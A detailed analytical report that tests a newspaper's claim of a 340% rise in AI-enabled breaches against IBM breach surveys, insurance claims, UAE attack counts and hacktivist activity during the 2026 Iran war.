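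Adding the two percentages is also questionable. Semperis describes the 40% as a share of respondents and the 44% as a share of ransomware victims, which would be a smaller group if some respondents were not attacked. The sum is valid only if both percentages are shares of the same group and nobody is counted in both. However, International Business Times describes the second group as "another 44 percent", so the wording on Semperis' page may be imprecise.

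Even then, the 84% is a share of respondents, not of attacks. Ransomware groups had targeted 69% of the respondents more than once in the previous 12 months. If a company suffered five attacks and only one involved AI, its employee could still truthfully report an attack involving AI.

Ransom payments also suggest that the respondents' experience differed from that of the victims in investigators' records. In the Semperis survey, 59% of organisations paid a ransom. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, so at most 31% did. The survey's payment rate is almost twice as high, though the periods and definitions differ. Its respondents may have suffered unusually serious attacks, or their answers about payment and AI may be less accurate than case files.

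## What surveys of breached organisations say about AI and cost

The closest published comparison for the Khaleej Times' figures is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, an annual survey of organisations that have suffered a data breach. The share of malicious breaches in which victims reported that attackers used AI rose 56% in a year, a large increase but far slower than 340% in six months. The average cost of a breach reached a record $4.99 million. The Iran war can't explain the record, because the survey covers breaches from March 2025 to February 2026, and the first strikes came on 28 February.

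### How IBM arrives at its figures

The Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, carries out the study, and IBM pays for it, analyses the results and publishes them. For the 2026 edition, Ponemon conducted 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade publication's close reading of the report. It interviewed people who knew the breach first-hand, such as finance managers and heads of security.

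The researchers build up the cost of each breach from four categories, which IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) sets out:

- Detection and escalation, such as forensic investigators, audits and crisis management.
- Notification, which means telling customers and regulators.
- Response after the breach, including help desks, credit monitoring, legal fees and fines.
- Lost business, from downtime, departing customers and damage to the company's reputation.

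Interviewees give a value on a number line for each cost category instead of sharing their accounts. This keeps exact amounts confidential and makes companies more willing to take part. Lost business made up almost a third of the 2025 average cost, and part of that figure is extrapolated because companies have no invoices for customers they failed to win.

IBM leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in its 2025 edition exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records each, so a breach of 89 million patients' data, like the one the Khaleej Times attributed to UnitedHealth, would not qualify. But IBM defines a breach broadly, as any event that may put confidential records at risk, even if the cause was an employee's mistake or a failed computer system. Malicious attacks caused only 55% of the breaches in the 2026 edition, up from 51% a year earlier, according to FM magazine's *Data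 breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

### The 56% rise in AI-enabled breaches

| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in which attackers used AI | 16% of "breaches" | 25% of malicious breaches |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost of AI-enabled breaches | $4.49 million | $6.04 million |
| Average cost in the Middle East | $7.29 million | $8 million |
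| Mean time to identify and contain a breach | 241 days | 247 days |

The 56% comes from comparing 25% with 16%, but IBM worded those two figures differently. In the 2025 edition, IBM described the 16% as a share of all breaches, which would mean that AI-enabled breaches fell slightly, from 16% to 14% of the total. If the 16% was instead a share of malicious breaches, they rose from about 8% of all breaches to 14%. IBM has the original answers and treats the two figures as comparable, so the 2025 wording was probably loose, but the published results don't confirm this.

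The 340% figure would be somewhat easier to reconcile with public breach counts if AI-enabled breaches started at 8% of all breaches instead of 16%. If other breaches stayed constant, the total would then rise by about 28% instead of 54%. The figure would still conflict with US counts, which fell over the six months in question.

Some summaries of the survey don't distinguish malicious breaches from all breaches. FM magazine's introduction says AI was involved in more than one in four data breaches, nearly double the true share of about 14%.

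The AI figures also rest on few cases. If each organisation contributed one breach, victims reported AI in about 50 breaches in the 2025 edition and about 80 in the 2026 edition. If the samples were random, those counts would be compatible with a true rise of anywhere from roughly 15% to 115%. IBM's samples are not random, so the real uncertainty is greater, but even the top of that range is about a third of 340%.

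Growth of 56% a year is about 25% in six months. At that rate, AI-enabled breaches would take more than three years to reach 4.4 times their starting level. The Khaleej Times reported that they reached it in six months.

IBM's percentage, however, is a share of breaches, while the newspaper's is an increase in the number of AI-enabled breaches. Ponemon recruits about 600 breached organisations every year, so the survey would look much the same if the number of breaches worldwide had doubled. It can show only whether AI became more common among breaches.

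A yearly average could also hide a late surge. Suppose breaches were spread evenly over the survey year and the AI-enabled share jumped 4.4-fold in October 2025, when the newspaper's six months began. To average 25% over the year, the share would have had to be about 10% from March to September and 46% from October to February. That is possible, but the share would first have had to fall well below the previous year's 16%.

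A surge could have happened without showing up in the 2026 edition, because many breaches that began in the winter would have been discovered too late to be included. The next edition should be a better test of whether there was a surge that winter, and it will also cover the war.

### How respondents know that an attacker used AI

IBM's figures on AI depend on the judgement of the victims, who usually have little evidence of whether the attacker used AI. According to ComplexDiscovery, 11% of organisations that had suffered a malicious attack told Ponemon they could not determine whether AI was involved. That is surprisingly low, and many respondents who answered "no" probably meant that they had seen no sign of AI.

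Even if AI was involved in all of the unclear cases, the 2026 share would be 36%, a rise of 125% from 16%, assuming nobody had been unsure the year before. A 340% rise would require many more unrecognised cases in 2026 than in 2025.

The types of attack respondents reported suggest that they mostly notice AI when it is conspicuous. IBM noted in its UK results that deepfake impersonation made up 45% of AI-enabled attacks in 2026, ahead of malware at 19% and phishing at 17%. A year earlier, phishing led with 37%, followed by deepfakes with 35%. If both years' figures are shares of malicious breaches, the share of breaches with deepfakes roughly doubled, from 6% to 11%, while the share with AI-generated phishing fell from 6% to 4%.

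Criminals probably did not write fewer phishing emails with AI in a year when chatbots became better and cheaper. More likely, people remember a fake video of their boss but no longer notice when an email is well written. Ponemon may also have changed the answers that respondents could choose from. The doubling of deepfake breaches is probably the most useful AI result, because someone who took part in a fake call can at least describe it.

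### Why AI-enabled breaches cost more

AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6.04 million, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches. The gap is about the same when they are compared with malicious attacks that didn't use AI, which cost an average of $5.03 million according to ComplexDiscovery. This second comparison is the fairest, since breaches caused by accidents may cost less.

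IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) treats the gap as an effect of AI, which it describes as "adding an average of USD 1 million per breach". It argues that faster attacks leave victims less time to respond, which leads to more disruption and more exposed data. This could well be true in some cases, but the survey can't establish that AI caused the gap, because the organisations that suffered AI-enabled attacks differed from the others in ways that also affect costs.

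AI-enabled breaches may cost more partly because of the industries they affect. AI-enabled attacks were most concentrated in financial services and energy, and breaches in financial services cost an average of $6.29 million, counting those with and without AI. Criminals may use deepfakes against banks because banks have money, and a breach at a bank would be expensive even without AI. High losses could also make AI more likely to be detected, because a company that has lost a great deal is more likely to pay for a thorough investigation, which is more likely to find signs of AI.

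The previous year's results are another reason for caution, because AI-enabled breaches cost only $50,000 more than the average in the 2025 edition. If using AI reliably added $1 million to the cost of a breach, most of that gap should have appeared in 2025 too. Attackers may have become much more effective within a year, but the change could also reflect the different organisations that took part in the two editions.

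Even if AI caused the whole gap, an extra $1 million on 14% of breaches would add only about $140,000 to the overall average, which rose by $550,000. British organisations reported AI in 22% of malicious breaches, yet their average cost per breach fell from £3.29 million to £3.13 million.

IBM's record average of $4.99 million is 12% higher than the year before, but it followed a 9% drop and is only about 2% above the 2024 figure of $4.88 million. Ordinary inflation over two years could account for the 2% increase.

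### The results for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

IBM's figures for the "Middle East" come from organisations in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so they are the closest match for a claim by a Dubai firm. The average breach there cost $8 million in 2026, according to GDN Online (2026). That was 10% more than in 2025 but less than the $8.75 million in 2024. Lost business made up $3.57 million of the total, followed by $2.17 million for response, $1.9 million for detection and $0.36 million for notification.

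Victims in the two countries reported AI in 26% of malicious breaches, and another 11% of respondents could not say whether AI was involved. Both figures are almost identical to the global ones. In the year before the war, therefore, AI-enabled breaches do not seem to have made up a larger share of successful attacks in the Gulf than elsewhere.

The regional sample is very small. Middle Eastern organisations made up 7% of the 600 in the 2025 edition, or about 42. If the 2026 sample was similar, the 26% represents about six organisations, and two more or fewer would move it to roughly 35% or 17%. Other regional samples are also small, such as the 34 organisations IBM (2026) used for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

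IBM's regional average supports one of the Rayad study's figures, $7.2 million per breach at large multinationals. IBM reported an average of $7.29 million for the Middle East in 2025, its latest regional figure when the Khaleej Times article appeared. A Gulf firm with large clients could easily lose that much in a breach.

The study's 48% increase is harder to match with IBM's figures. IBM's Middle East average fell 17% between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Comparing the 2024 global average with the 2025 Middle East average gives a 49% increase, but that reflects the change of region, not a rise in costs. It is unclear from the article whether Rayad Group used IBM's figures.

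Ponemon contacted the same organisations again in May 2026, more than two months into the war, and 456 replied. The follow-up results IBM published cover awareness of powerful new AI models and plans for security spending, but do not include a new count of breaches.

### How far to trust surveys of losses

Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explained why surveys measure cybercrime losses poorly. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so the average depends heavily on whether the sample includes them and whether they answer accurately. In a 2007 survey of phishing victims, the median loss was $200 but the mean was $857. If the losses follow a distribution economists use for wealth, a gap that large implies that 1% of the victims bore 59% of the losses.

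Mistakes do not cancel out either, because a respondent can understate a loss by at most its full value but can overstate it by any amount. In a 2006 US survey of identity theft, researchers discarded two implausible answers out of about 5,000. Keeping them would have tripled the estimate of national losses.

The problem is worst when researchers scale up a survey of the general population. If one of 1,000 respondents falsely reports a loss of $50,000, the average rises by $50, which adds $10 billion to the estimated losses for a population of 200 million.

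IBM avoids this error because it surveys only organisations that had a breach and does not publish a national or global total. It also excludes the largest breaches, which protects its average from extreme cases. But a few costly breaches can still skew the averages for smaller groups in the survey. About 80 of the breaches were AI-enabled, so four that each cost $20 million more than usual would raise that group's average by about $1 million, enough to produce the whole gap. Medians would help readers judge whether this happened, but IBM's headline comparisons use averages.

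The Rayad study's average is even more sensitive to a single large loss if the firm had few cases. In a sample of 50, one loss of about $120 million could raise the average from the implied starting cost of $4.86 million to $7.2 million, even if every other breach cost the same as before.

IBM acknowledges that Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement instead of at random, and it believes the sample favours those with more mature security programmes. The researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different experiences. IBM therefore warns readers not to calculate margins of error or confidence intervals, and the 15% to 115% range given above only illustrates how much chance could matter.

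ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM also sells security products, including the identity, encryption and automation tools that the findings favour. In 2025, IBM credited AI-powered defences with bringing costs down. In 2026, it blamed faster attacks for pushing costs up and recommended more AI-powered defences. Both explanations may be right, but the survey was not designed to test either. IBM's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its interpretation than to doubt its numbers, since it published a fall in costs when the survey found one.

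The main defence of the survey is that Ponemon has repeated it for two decades. An imperfect method can still reveal a trend if its flaws stay the same from year to year. Ponemon recruits different organisations each time but matches them by industry, size, location and size of breach, so the long series of average costs is reasonably informative about large changes.

The defence is much weaker for AI. IBM first asked about attackers' use of AI in the 2025 edition, so the trend has only two points. The flaws have probably not stayed the same either. Victims and their investigators hear more about AI every year and may be quicker to suspect it, which could explain part of the 56%.

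### What insurance claims show

Insurance claims are a useful check on surveys because an insurer normally examines a loss before paying for it. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) separates the number of claims per policy from the average cost per claim. For large businesses, the average cost per claim nearly doubled in 2025, while the number of claims fell from 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to about 10, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). This implies that the cost per policy rose by roughly a third.

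The average claim from mid-sized companies rose 23%, to about $759,000, while the average from small companies fell by a third, to about $142,000.

Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that the average claim at Coalition, an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, also fell in 2025, by 19% to $116,000, while claim frequency rose 3%. In Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), hijacked or impersonated business email accounts and fraudulent money transfers made up 58% of claims. AI-written messages and cloned voices should help criminals commit these crimes, so a 3% rise in all claims is modest.

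Chubb's data is good evidence that the largest losses at big companies grew, and it makes the Rayad study's 48% rise in costs for multinationals more credible. It does not support a surge in the number of breaches at those companies, because claims became rarer. But the drop in claims, like the public breach counts, does not rule out a large rise in a small category of breaches.

Both insurers' data covers 2025, so it overlaps with only three of the newspaper's six months and none of the war. The published figures also do not separate out claims that involved AI. Policyholders are not typical companies, and Coalition credits the fall in its average claim to better security and faster responses among its customers.

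Insurance claims may never reveal much about the war's effect in the Gulf. Hancock (2026), in *From missiles to malware*, reports that few businesses in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have cyber insurance compared with those in the United States and Britain. Many policies also exclude or limit cover for acts of war and attacks by states. A Gulf company that lost its data to Iranian hackers might therefore be uninsured or unable to claim.

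### The $52 billion and $78 billion totals

A web search found no other source for the worldwide totals that the Khaleej Times printed, $52 billion for 2025 and a possible $78 billion for 2026. IBM's survey can't provide a worldwide total because it measures the average cost of a breach, not the number of breaches.

Dividing $52 billion by IBM's 2025 average of $4.44 million gives about 11,700 breaches. That is close to the 12,195 breaches in the 2025 edition of Verizon's report, so somebody could have reached a similar total by multiplying Verizon's count by IBM's average. There is no evidence that anyone did, and the result would not be a sound estimate of global costs, because Verizon counts only the breaches that its contributors know about and IBM's average excludes the smallest and largest breaches.

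The number of incidents implied by a $52 billion total depends heavily on the average cost used. At Coalition's $116,000 per claim, it would be almost 450,000. Anyone estimating a worldwide total has to guess how many breaches went unreported and what each of them cost, and small changes in those guesses can move the total by tens of billions of dollars. The forecast of $78 billion also relies on a guess about growth.

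## Attack counts before and after the war began

Hostile cyber activity in the Middle East rose sharply after 28 February 2026. Most of the recorded increase came from failed break-in attempts and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, so the increase is weak evidence about breaches. AI probably helped some attackers work faster, but the timing of the rise and the kinds of attack are easier to explain as a reaction to the war by hacktivists, hackers who act for a political cause.

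### The UAE government's count

One day after its article on the 340% rise, Khaleej Times reported a different increase, this time from a named source. *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026) reports that Mohammed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's cybersecurity chief, put attacks on the country at about 600,000 a day, up from around 200,000 before the war. That is a 200% rise in attempted attacks, not breaches.

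The starting figure is uncertain because officials gave very different numbers before the war. In January 2025, the UAE's Cyber Security Council counted more than 200,000 attacks a day on strategic sectors (Aletihad, *Cyber Security announces countering 200,000 cyberattacks daily from terrorist groups*, 2025). Four weeks later, Al Kuwaiti put the daily average for key sectors at just over 50,000 (Aletihad, *50,000 electronic attacks countered daily by UAE Cybersecurity Council*, 2025). In October 2025, he put the figure at nearly 150,000 (Ata, *UAE faces nearly 150,000 cyberattacks everyday*). On 18 February 2026, ten days before the first strike on Iran, he gave a range of 90,000 to 200,000 (Aletihad, *71.4% of cyber threats targeting UAE state-sponsored*, 2026).

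The wartime figures vary too. In May the council announced more than 800,000 attacks a day, according to Rasheed, in *UAE faces over 800,000 cyberattacks daily*. Al Kuwaiti put the number for a single day, 15 September, at 640,000, according to The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026). The size of the rise depends heavily on which two numbers a writer picks:

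| Daily attempts before the war | Rise to 600,000 | Rise to 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 567% | 789% |
| 150,000 | 300% | 433% |
| 200,000 | 200% | 300% |

A rise from 150,000 in October to 660,000 in late March would be exactly 340% in just under six months. Al Kuwaiti's wartime range of 500,000 to 700,000 includes 660,000, so someone could have turned a count of attempts into a claim about AI-enabled breaches. There is no evidence that anyone did, and other pairs of official numbers give very different percentages.

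It is also unclear what the council counts as an attack. In its January 2025 breakdown, "incorrect configurations" were the largest category at 27%, ahead of malware at 22% and scanning and login attempts at 15%. An incorrect configuration is usually a defender's mistake, such as a database left open to the internet, so the total may include weaknesses as well as attacks. The payments company Mastercard (2025) counted just over 17,000 cyberattacks on the UAE in 2025. At 150,000 a day, the council would count that many in less than three hours. Both numbers could be right, because they measure different things.

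Better detection could also have raised the total. According to Rasheed, the council launched a facility in May 2026 to develop AI tools that predict and detect attacks, and later presented a model that identifies malicious files.

How much of the total came from Iran is also unknown. Al Kuwaiti told Dubai Eye 103.8, a radio station, that attacks had averaged 600,000 to 800,000 a day since 28 February, but he did not say how many Iran had carried out. Criminals with no interest in the war presumably carried out some of them.

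Some press coverage was careless. In August, Ata reported in *600,000 attacks a day* that the UAE was stopping 416 attacks every second, which would be 36 million a day. The correct rate for 600,000 a day is 416 a minute, or about seven a second.

### Why tripled attempts need not mean tripled breaches

Al Kuwaiti's statement of 18 February is unusually useful because it included confirmed incidents as well as attempts. There had been 128 confirmed incidents since the start of the year. Aletihad breaks them down by percentage, which converts to 49 defaced websites, 33 data leaks, 17 data breaches, 13 cases in which an intruder had gained a foothold, 10 ransomware attacks and 6 denial-of-service attacks.

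At 90,000 to 200,000 attempts a day, the council's systems would have logged between 4.4 million and 9.8 million in those 49 days. About one in 34,000 to one in 77,000 attempts became a confirmed incident. Breaches were rarer, even if all the data leaks count as breaches.

Tripling the attempts would triple the incidents only if the extra attempts were as likely to succeed as the old ones. Suppose attempts rose from 200,000 to 600,000 a day, but the additional 400,000 succeeded a tenth as often because they were mostly crude automated probes. Incidents would then rise by only 20%. A few skilled state hackers could also cause many additional breaches without visibly changing a count in the hundreds of thousands.

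An updated count of confirmed incidents would help to settle this. On 1 April, Khaleej Times listed data breaches and leaks among the wartime attacks but did not say how many there were. Al Kuwaiti called the country's cyberspace "100 per cent secure", but he also said that some sectors, particularly financial services, had recovered within 24 hours, so some attacks must have got through.

### Other measures of the wartime rise

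Private researchers also recorded more hostile activity. Cypherleak, a UAE-based security firm, gave its figures to The National. ASIS International's *Cyberattack Activity Linked to the Middle East Increases* summarises a report by NCC Group, a British security company. Lavrova's *Current cyberthreats in the Middle East*, written for the Russian company Positive Technologies, analyses a year of attacks across 16 countries.

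| Source | What it counts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cypherleak, region | Attacks that groups claim on Telegram | Up about 175% at the start of the war |
| Cypherleak, Saudi Arabia | Telegram posts relevant to cyberattacks | From 55 to about 872 by 6 April |
| NCC Group | Hacktivism related to the war | More attacks, countries and groups |
| Positive Technologies | Attacks found in public sources, on Telegram and on criminal forums | 51% of the attacks in the year from April 2025 came in its last quarter |

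Cypherleak's data is good evidence that hacktivists posted much more on Telegram, but a claim there is not a confirmed attack. The groups want publicity and often amplify one another's claims, so a single attack, real or invented, can produce many posts. The Saudi figure is a nearly 16-fold rise from a low starting point, and it includes posts about testing for weaknesses.

A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, describes "massive spikes in cyber-relevant activity" in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. However, Cypherleak found that direct hacktivism in Qatar had declined by April and posts had shifted towards general discussion of threats. The number of "cyber-relevant" posts can therefore rise while attacks fall.

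NCC Group concluded that groups linked to the Iranian state had mostly carried out "high-visibility, low-impact operations". Most were denial-of-service attacks, data leaks and website defacements. It considered Iran's capabilities degraded but still working, despite a near-total internet blackout there. It attributed this to the attackers' existing access to foreign networks and their ability to use infrastructure and front companies abroad.

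The Positive Technologies study is the most informative of the three because it covers several quarters before the war. Its data for the first quarter of 2026 stops on 11 March, so 51% of the year's attacks came in 70 days. The daily rate was about four times that of the previous nine months. If attacks stayed at the earlier rate through January and most of February, the first 12 days of the war averaged roughly 19 times as many a day.

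Almost the entire increase came from denial-of-service attacks. They were involved in 83% of the first quarter's attacks and 42% of the whole year's. The quarter accounted for 51% of the year's attacks, and 83% of 51% is about 42%, so nearly all of the year's denial-of-service attacks came in that quarter. Excluding them, the daily rate of recorded attacks was about 30% lower than in the previous nine months. A denial-of-service attack exposes no data by itself, so this surge in disruption does not amount to a surge in breaches.

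The apparent fall in other attacks may not be real. Lavrova cautions that most attacks never become public and that others become known only long afterwards, whereas hacktivists advertise theirs immediately. The study also mentions more than 250 hacktivist attacks in one week of June 2025, some of them denial-of-service attacks, which is hard to reconcile with how few such attacks it counts in the earlier quarters. Its database probably omits many small attacks.

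### What happened after March

The hacktivist surge faded within weeks. *Middle East cyber threats enter a new phase as ransomware surges* (Sandle, 2026) reported that hacktivist activity declined after March while ransomware groups continued to expand. *Ransomware activity rises across Middle East as criminal groups attack Gulf* (Essaid, 2026) described hackers turning their attention to Gulf businesses and infrastructure.

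Cypherleak saw the mix of attacks change sooner. In early March, about 90% of the activity groups claimed on Telegram was denial-of-service and 10% was intrusion. By April, denial-of-service attacks were only a small part of the posts, and claims of breaches and lasting network access, which are harder to verify, had become more prominent.

Ransomware matters more than hacktivism for a claim about breaches, because ransomware gangs commonly steal data before they lock it. But the gangs were active in the Gulf before the war. In the Positive Technologies data, the UAE's share of the region's attacks peaked at 37% in the last quarter of 2025. One group, Coinbase Cartel, attacked several organisations at the same time, mainly in real estate, using stolen credentials and suppliers' genuine accounts to get into networks. The ransomware growth after March may therefore partly continue the earlier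 trend.

The UAE's official total did not fall when hacktivism did. It was higher in May than at the start of April, and still above 600,000 in September. In The Filipino Times' *UAE faces 800,000 daily cyberattacks amid rising ai-driven threats*, Al Kuwaiti says the country faces about 800,000 attacks a day even in relatively calm periods. The total does not seem to follow the intensity of the conflict very closely, perhaps because attackers left automated tools running after the early surge or because the council improved its detection.

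Officials continued to report serious attempts. The council said it had stopped attacks on financial firms in July. According to Aletihad's *UAE Cybersecurity Council thwarts advanced attacks targeting vital sectors* (2026), the council also said it had stopped coordinated attacks on aviation, energy and education in August, and that defenders had contained the intrusions before the attackers achieved their objectives.

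### Stryker and the wipers

The best-documented attack of the war hit Stryker, a US maker of medical technology, on 11 March 2026. Stryker filed a report with the US financial regulator that day and another the next. A breach at UnitedHealth should also have left this kind of record. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that the attack had crippled Stryker's operations worldwide and that many employees had gone home because they couldn't work. The attack may have been the first known major cyber disruption of an American organisation since the strikes on Iran began.

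Handala, a pro-Iranian group, claimed responsibility, though neither Stryker nor any government agency had confirmed an Iranian connection at that point. The attack disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker's manufacturing was fully operational again by 9 April, according to MassDevice, a trade publication.

According to a summary of the investigation by Paubox, an email security company, the attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create another with control over the whole system. They then used Intune, Microsoft's software for managing company computers and phones, to send its built-in wipe command to about 80,000 devices. Investigators also found a file that the attackers had used to hide their commands. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* reports that the preliminary analysis had found no malware.

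The steps investigators described do not involve AI. An attacker with an administrator's account can erase a company's devices using the function its staff use to erase a lost phone. The attackers could still have used a chatbot to prepare.

Stryker is also an example of why analysts shouldn't take claims on Telegram at face value. Handala claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data and then erased more than 200,000 systems. Investigators put the number of devices at about 80,000 and found no sign that any data had been stolen. Breach counts that require data theft would therefore exclude one of the most damaging attacks of the war.

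Less is known about the wipers used against the UAE. In *الكويتي* (خليل, 2026), a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Emarat Al Youm, Al Kuwaiti described an attack meant to destroy data at a private company whose infrastructure supports the government. He called it one of the most dangerous the country had faced and said defenders had protected the data. In November he warned that wipers were meant to disable vital facilities, according to Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي* (2026). Four days later he discussed Iran's use of them at a police summit in Dubai, as Al Shouk reported.

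These statements make it likely that attackers tried to destroy data in the UAE, but they are an official's descriptions, not technical reports that outsiders could examine. In the spring, Al Kuwaiti said that hackers used AI to write fluent phishing emails about current events, and that links in these emails could install a wiper. In his account, AI helped deliver the wiper, which could itself be ordinary software.

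Some other wartime attacks did expose data. Lavrova reports that Handala broke into Israel's largest healthcare network and immediately published the medical records of more than 10,000 patients, without asking for a ransom. Hackers also took over an Iranian religious calendar app with more than 5 million downloads and sent its users messages urging the military to surrender. Lavrova's account of these two attacks does not mention AI.

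The study does describe one AI-driven campaign from the same quarter, which researchers at the security company HarfangLab discovered and named RedKitten. The attackers used deepfake videos on social media to win people's trust before sending them malware. The targets were Iranian protesters, so this campaign is poor evidence of an AI-enabled Iranian offensive against Gulf companies.

### Whether AI explains the rise

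Al Kuwaiti's statements about ChatGPT are the most direct claims about AI. In a podcast, according to Khaleej Times, he also named WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals, and said that hackers used such tools to find weaknesses, write malicious code and automate attacks. This is plausible, since AI companies have caught state-backed hackers doing much the same. But he did not say how many attacks involved AI, and the newspaper did not report how the council had identified the tools, which a defender can rarely do from its own logs.

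He also said that AI use in cyber warfare was "previously non-existent" and had become widespread. But in January 2025, 13 months before the war, his own council announced that recent break-in attempts had involved AI and that attackers were increasingly using it to improve malware, including ransomware. Taken literally, his statement greatly overstates how much changed during the war.

The council's best-known announcement about AI-powered attacks also came before the war. Khaleej Times' *UAE foils organised terrorist cyberattack targeting vital sectors* (2026) is dated 21 February, a week before the first strike on Iran. The council said it had stopped organised attacks "of a terrorist nature", including attempts to break into networks, deploy ransomware and trick people with phishing. According to The National's *UAE foils AI-powered ‘terrorist cyber attacks’ on vital sectors*, the council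 said the attackers had used AI to develop sophisticated offensive tools, and called this a "qualitative shift" in terrorist groups' methods.

The Star's *UAE says it foiled a wave of cyberattacks on vital sectors* (2026) noted that the authorities did not identify the groups or say how many attacks there were or exactly when they happened. The announcement is evidence that the UAE was worried about AI-enabled attacks during the six months the Khaleej Times reported on, but not that the war caused them. Defenders also stopped these attacks, so they don't count as breaches.

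Iranian groups also used AI before the war. Lavrova describes a June 2025 phishing campaign by APT35, a group that researchers believe works for Iran. The group sent Israeli journalists and cybersecurity experts AI-generated emails and WhatsApp messages that directed them to fake Gmail login pages. Google's 2025 report also describes an Iranian state-backed group using Gemini.

The claim about the war is true only if Iranian use of AI increased after 28 February. AI companies could help show whether it did by publishing how many accounts they linked to Iranian groups each month and what the users of those accounts asked for.

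Analysts in the region generally say AI helps attackers do more of what they already do. Help AG, the cybersecurity arm of the UAE telecoms operator e&, called it a "force multiplier" that speeds up reconnaissance and lets attackers adapt their techniques in real time, according to Fortune. Analysts cited by daily.dev thought AI helped attackers operate at greater volume, through automated probing and more convincing phishing, without necessarily making them more sophisticated. If they are right, AI should raise the number of attempts considerably more than the number of breaches.

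AI is a weak explanation for the March surge. Hacktivists can launch denial-of-service attacks cheaply with botnets (networks of hijacked devices), and they did so long before chatbots existed. AI tools also did not suddenly improve on 28 February, so they could explain a gradual rise over the winter but not a jump within days of the first strikes.

A similar surge occurred in the previous war between Israel and Iran, when AI tools were weaker. The Lieber Institute's *Firewalls and Fault Lines* (2025), published by the US military academy at West Point, put the increase in attacks by Iranian state-sponsored hackers at 700% after 13 June 2025. That figure may be no more reliable than the 340%, but it suggests that people reported very large wartime increases before anyone attributed them to AI.

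### How to measure the war's effect

Separating the war's effect from the existing trend would require counting attacks the same way from well before the war began until well after. The UAE's total does not meet this standard. Besides adding detection tools, the council ran special exercises across several sectors on 16 March and sends out more than 200 threat bulletins a day, and people who expect an attack report more suspicious events.

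Attacks would probably have increased somewhat without the new war. Israel's National Cyber Directorate recorded more than 26,000 attacks in 2025, up 55% in a year, according to Lavrova, although the June war contributed to the rise. A researcher who compared only the months before and after 28 February 2026 would attribute all background growth to the new war.

A comparison region solves much of this problem. In an invented example, 10 in every 1,000 Gulf companies suffered an AI-enabled breach in the six months before the war, and 18 did in the six months after it began. Over the same period, the rate in a region far from the conflict rose from 10 to 13 per 1,000. The Gulf rate rose by a factor of 1.8 and the other by a factor of 1.3, so the war's effect would be an increase of about 38% (1.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.38) rather than 80%.

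The method works only if attacks in the two regions followed similar trends before the war, which researchers would have to check using several earlier periods. The comparison region would also have to be one that the attackers mostly ignored. That rules out Australia, Cyprus, Germany, Jordan, Israel and the United States, which are all on NCC Group's list of likely targets. Latin America might be suitable, but criminals could have shifted their attention from there to the Gulf, which would lower the comparison rate and exaggerate the war's effect.

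To show that the war increased AI-enabled breaches specifically, researchers would have to make one more comparison, with breaches that didn't involve AI. If both kinds grew by 38% in the Gulf relative to the other region, the war attracted more attackers but did not make them rely more on AI. They would also have to date each breach by when the intruder got in and wait, perhaps for more than a year, for the breaches that take longer to discover.

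The UAE could run a simpler test with its existing records. In Euronews' *Every Iranian strike came with a cyberattack, UAE cyber chief says* (2026), Al Kuwaiti said that cyberattacks accompanied every Iranian strike on the country. If so, daily cyberattack counts should jump on days of missile and drone attacks and fall in between. Publishing those counts would let outsiders check the war's link to cyberattacks without naming victims, though the link would be only to attempted attacks, not breaches.
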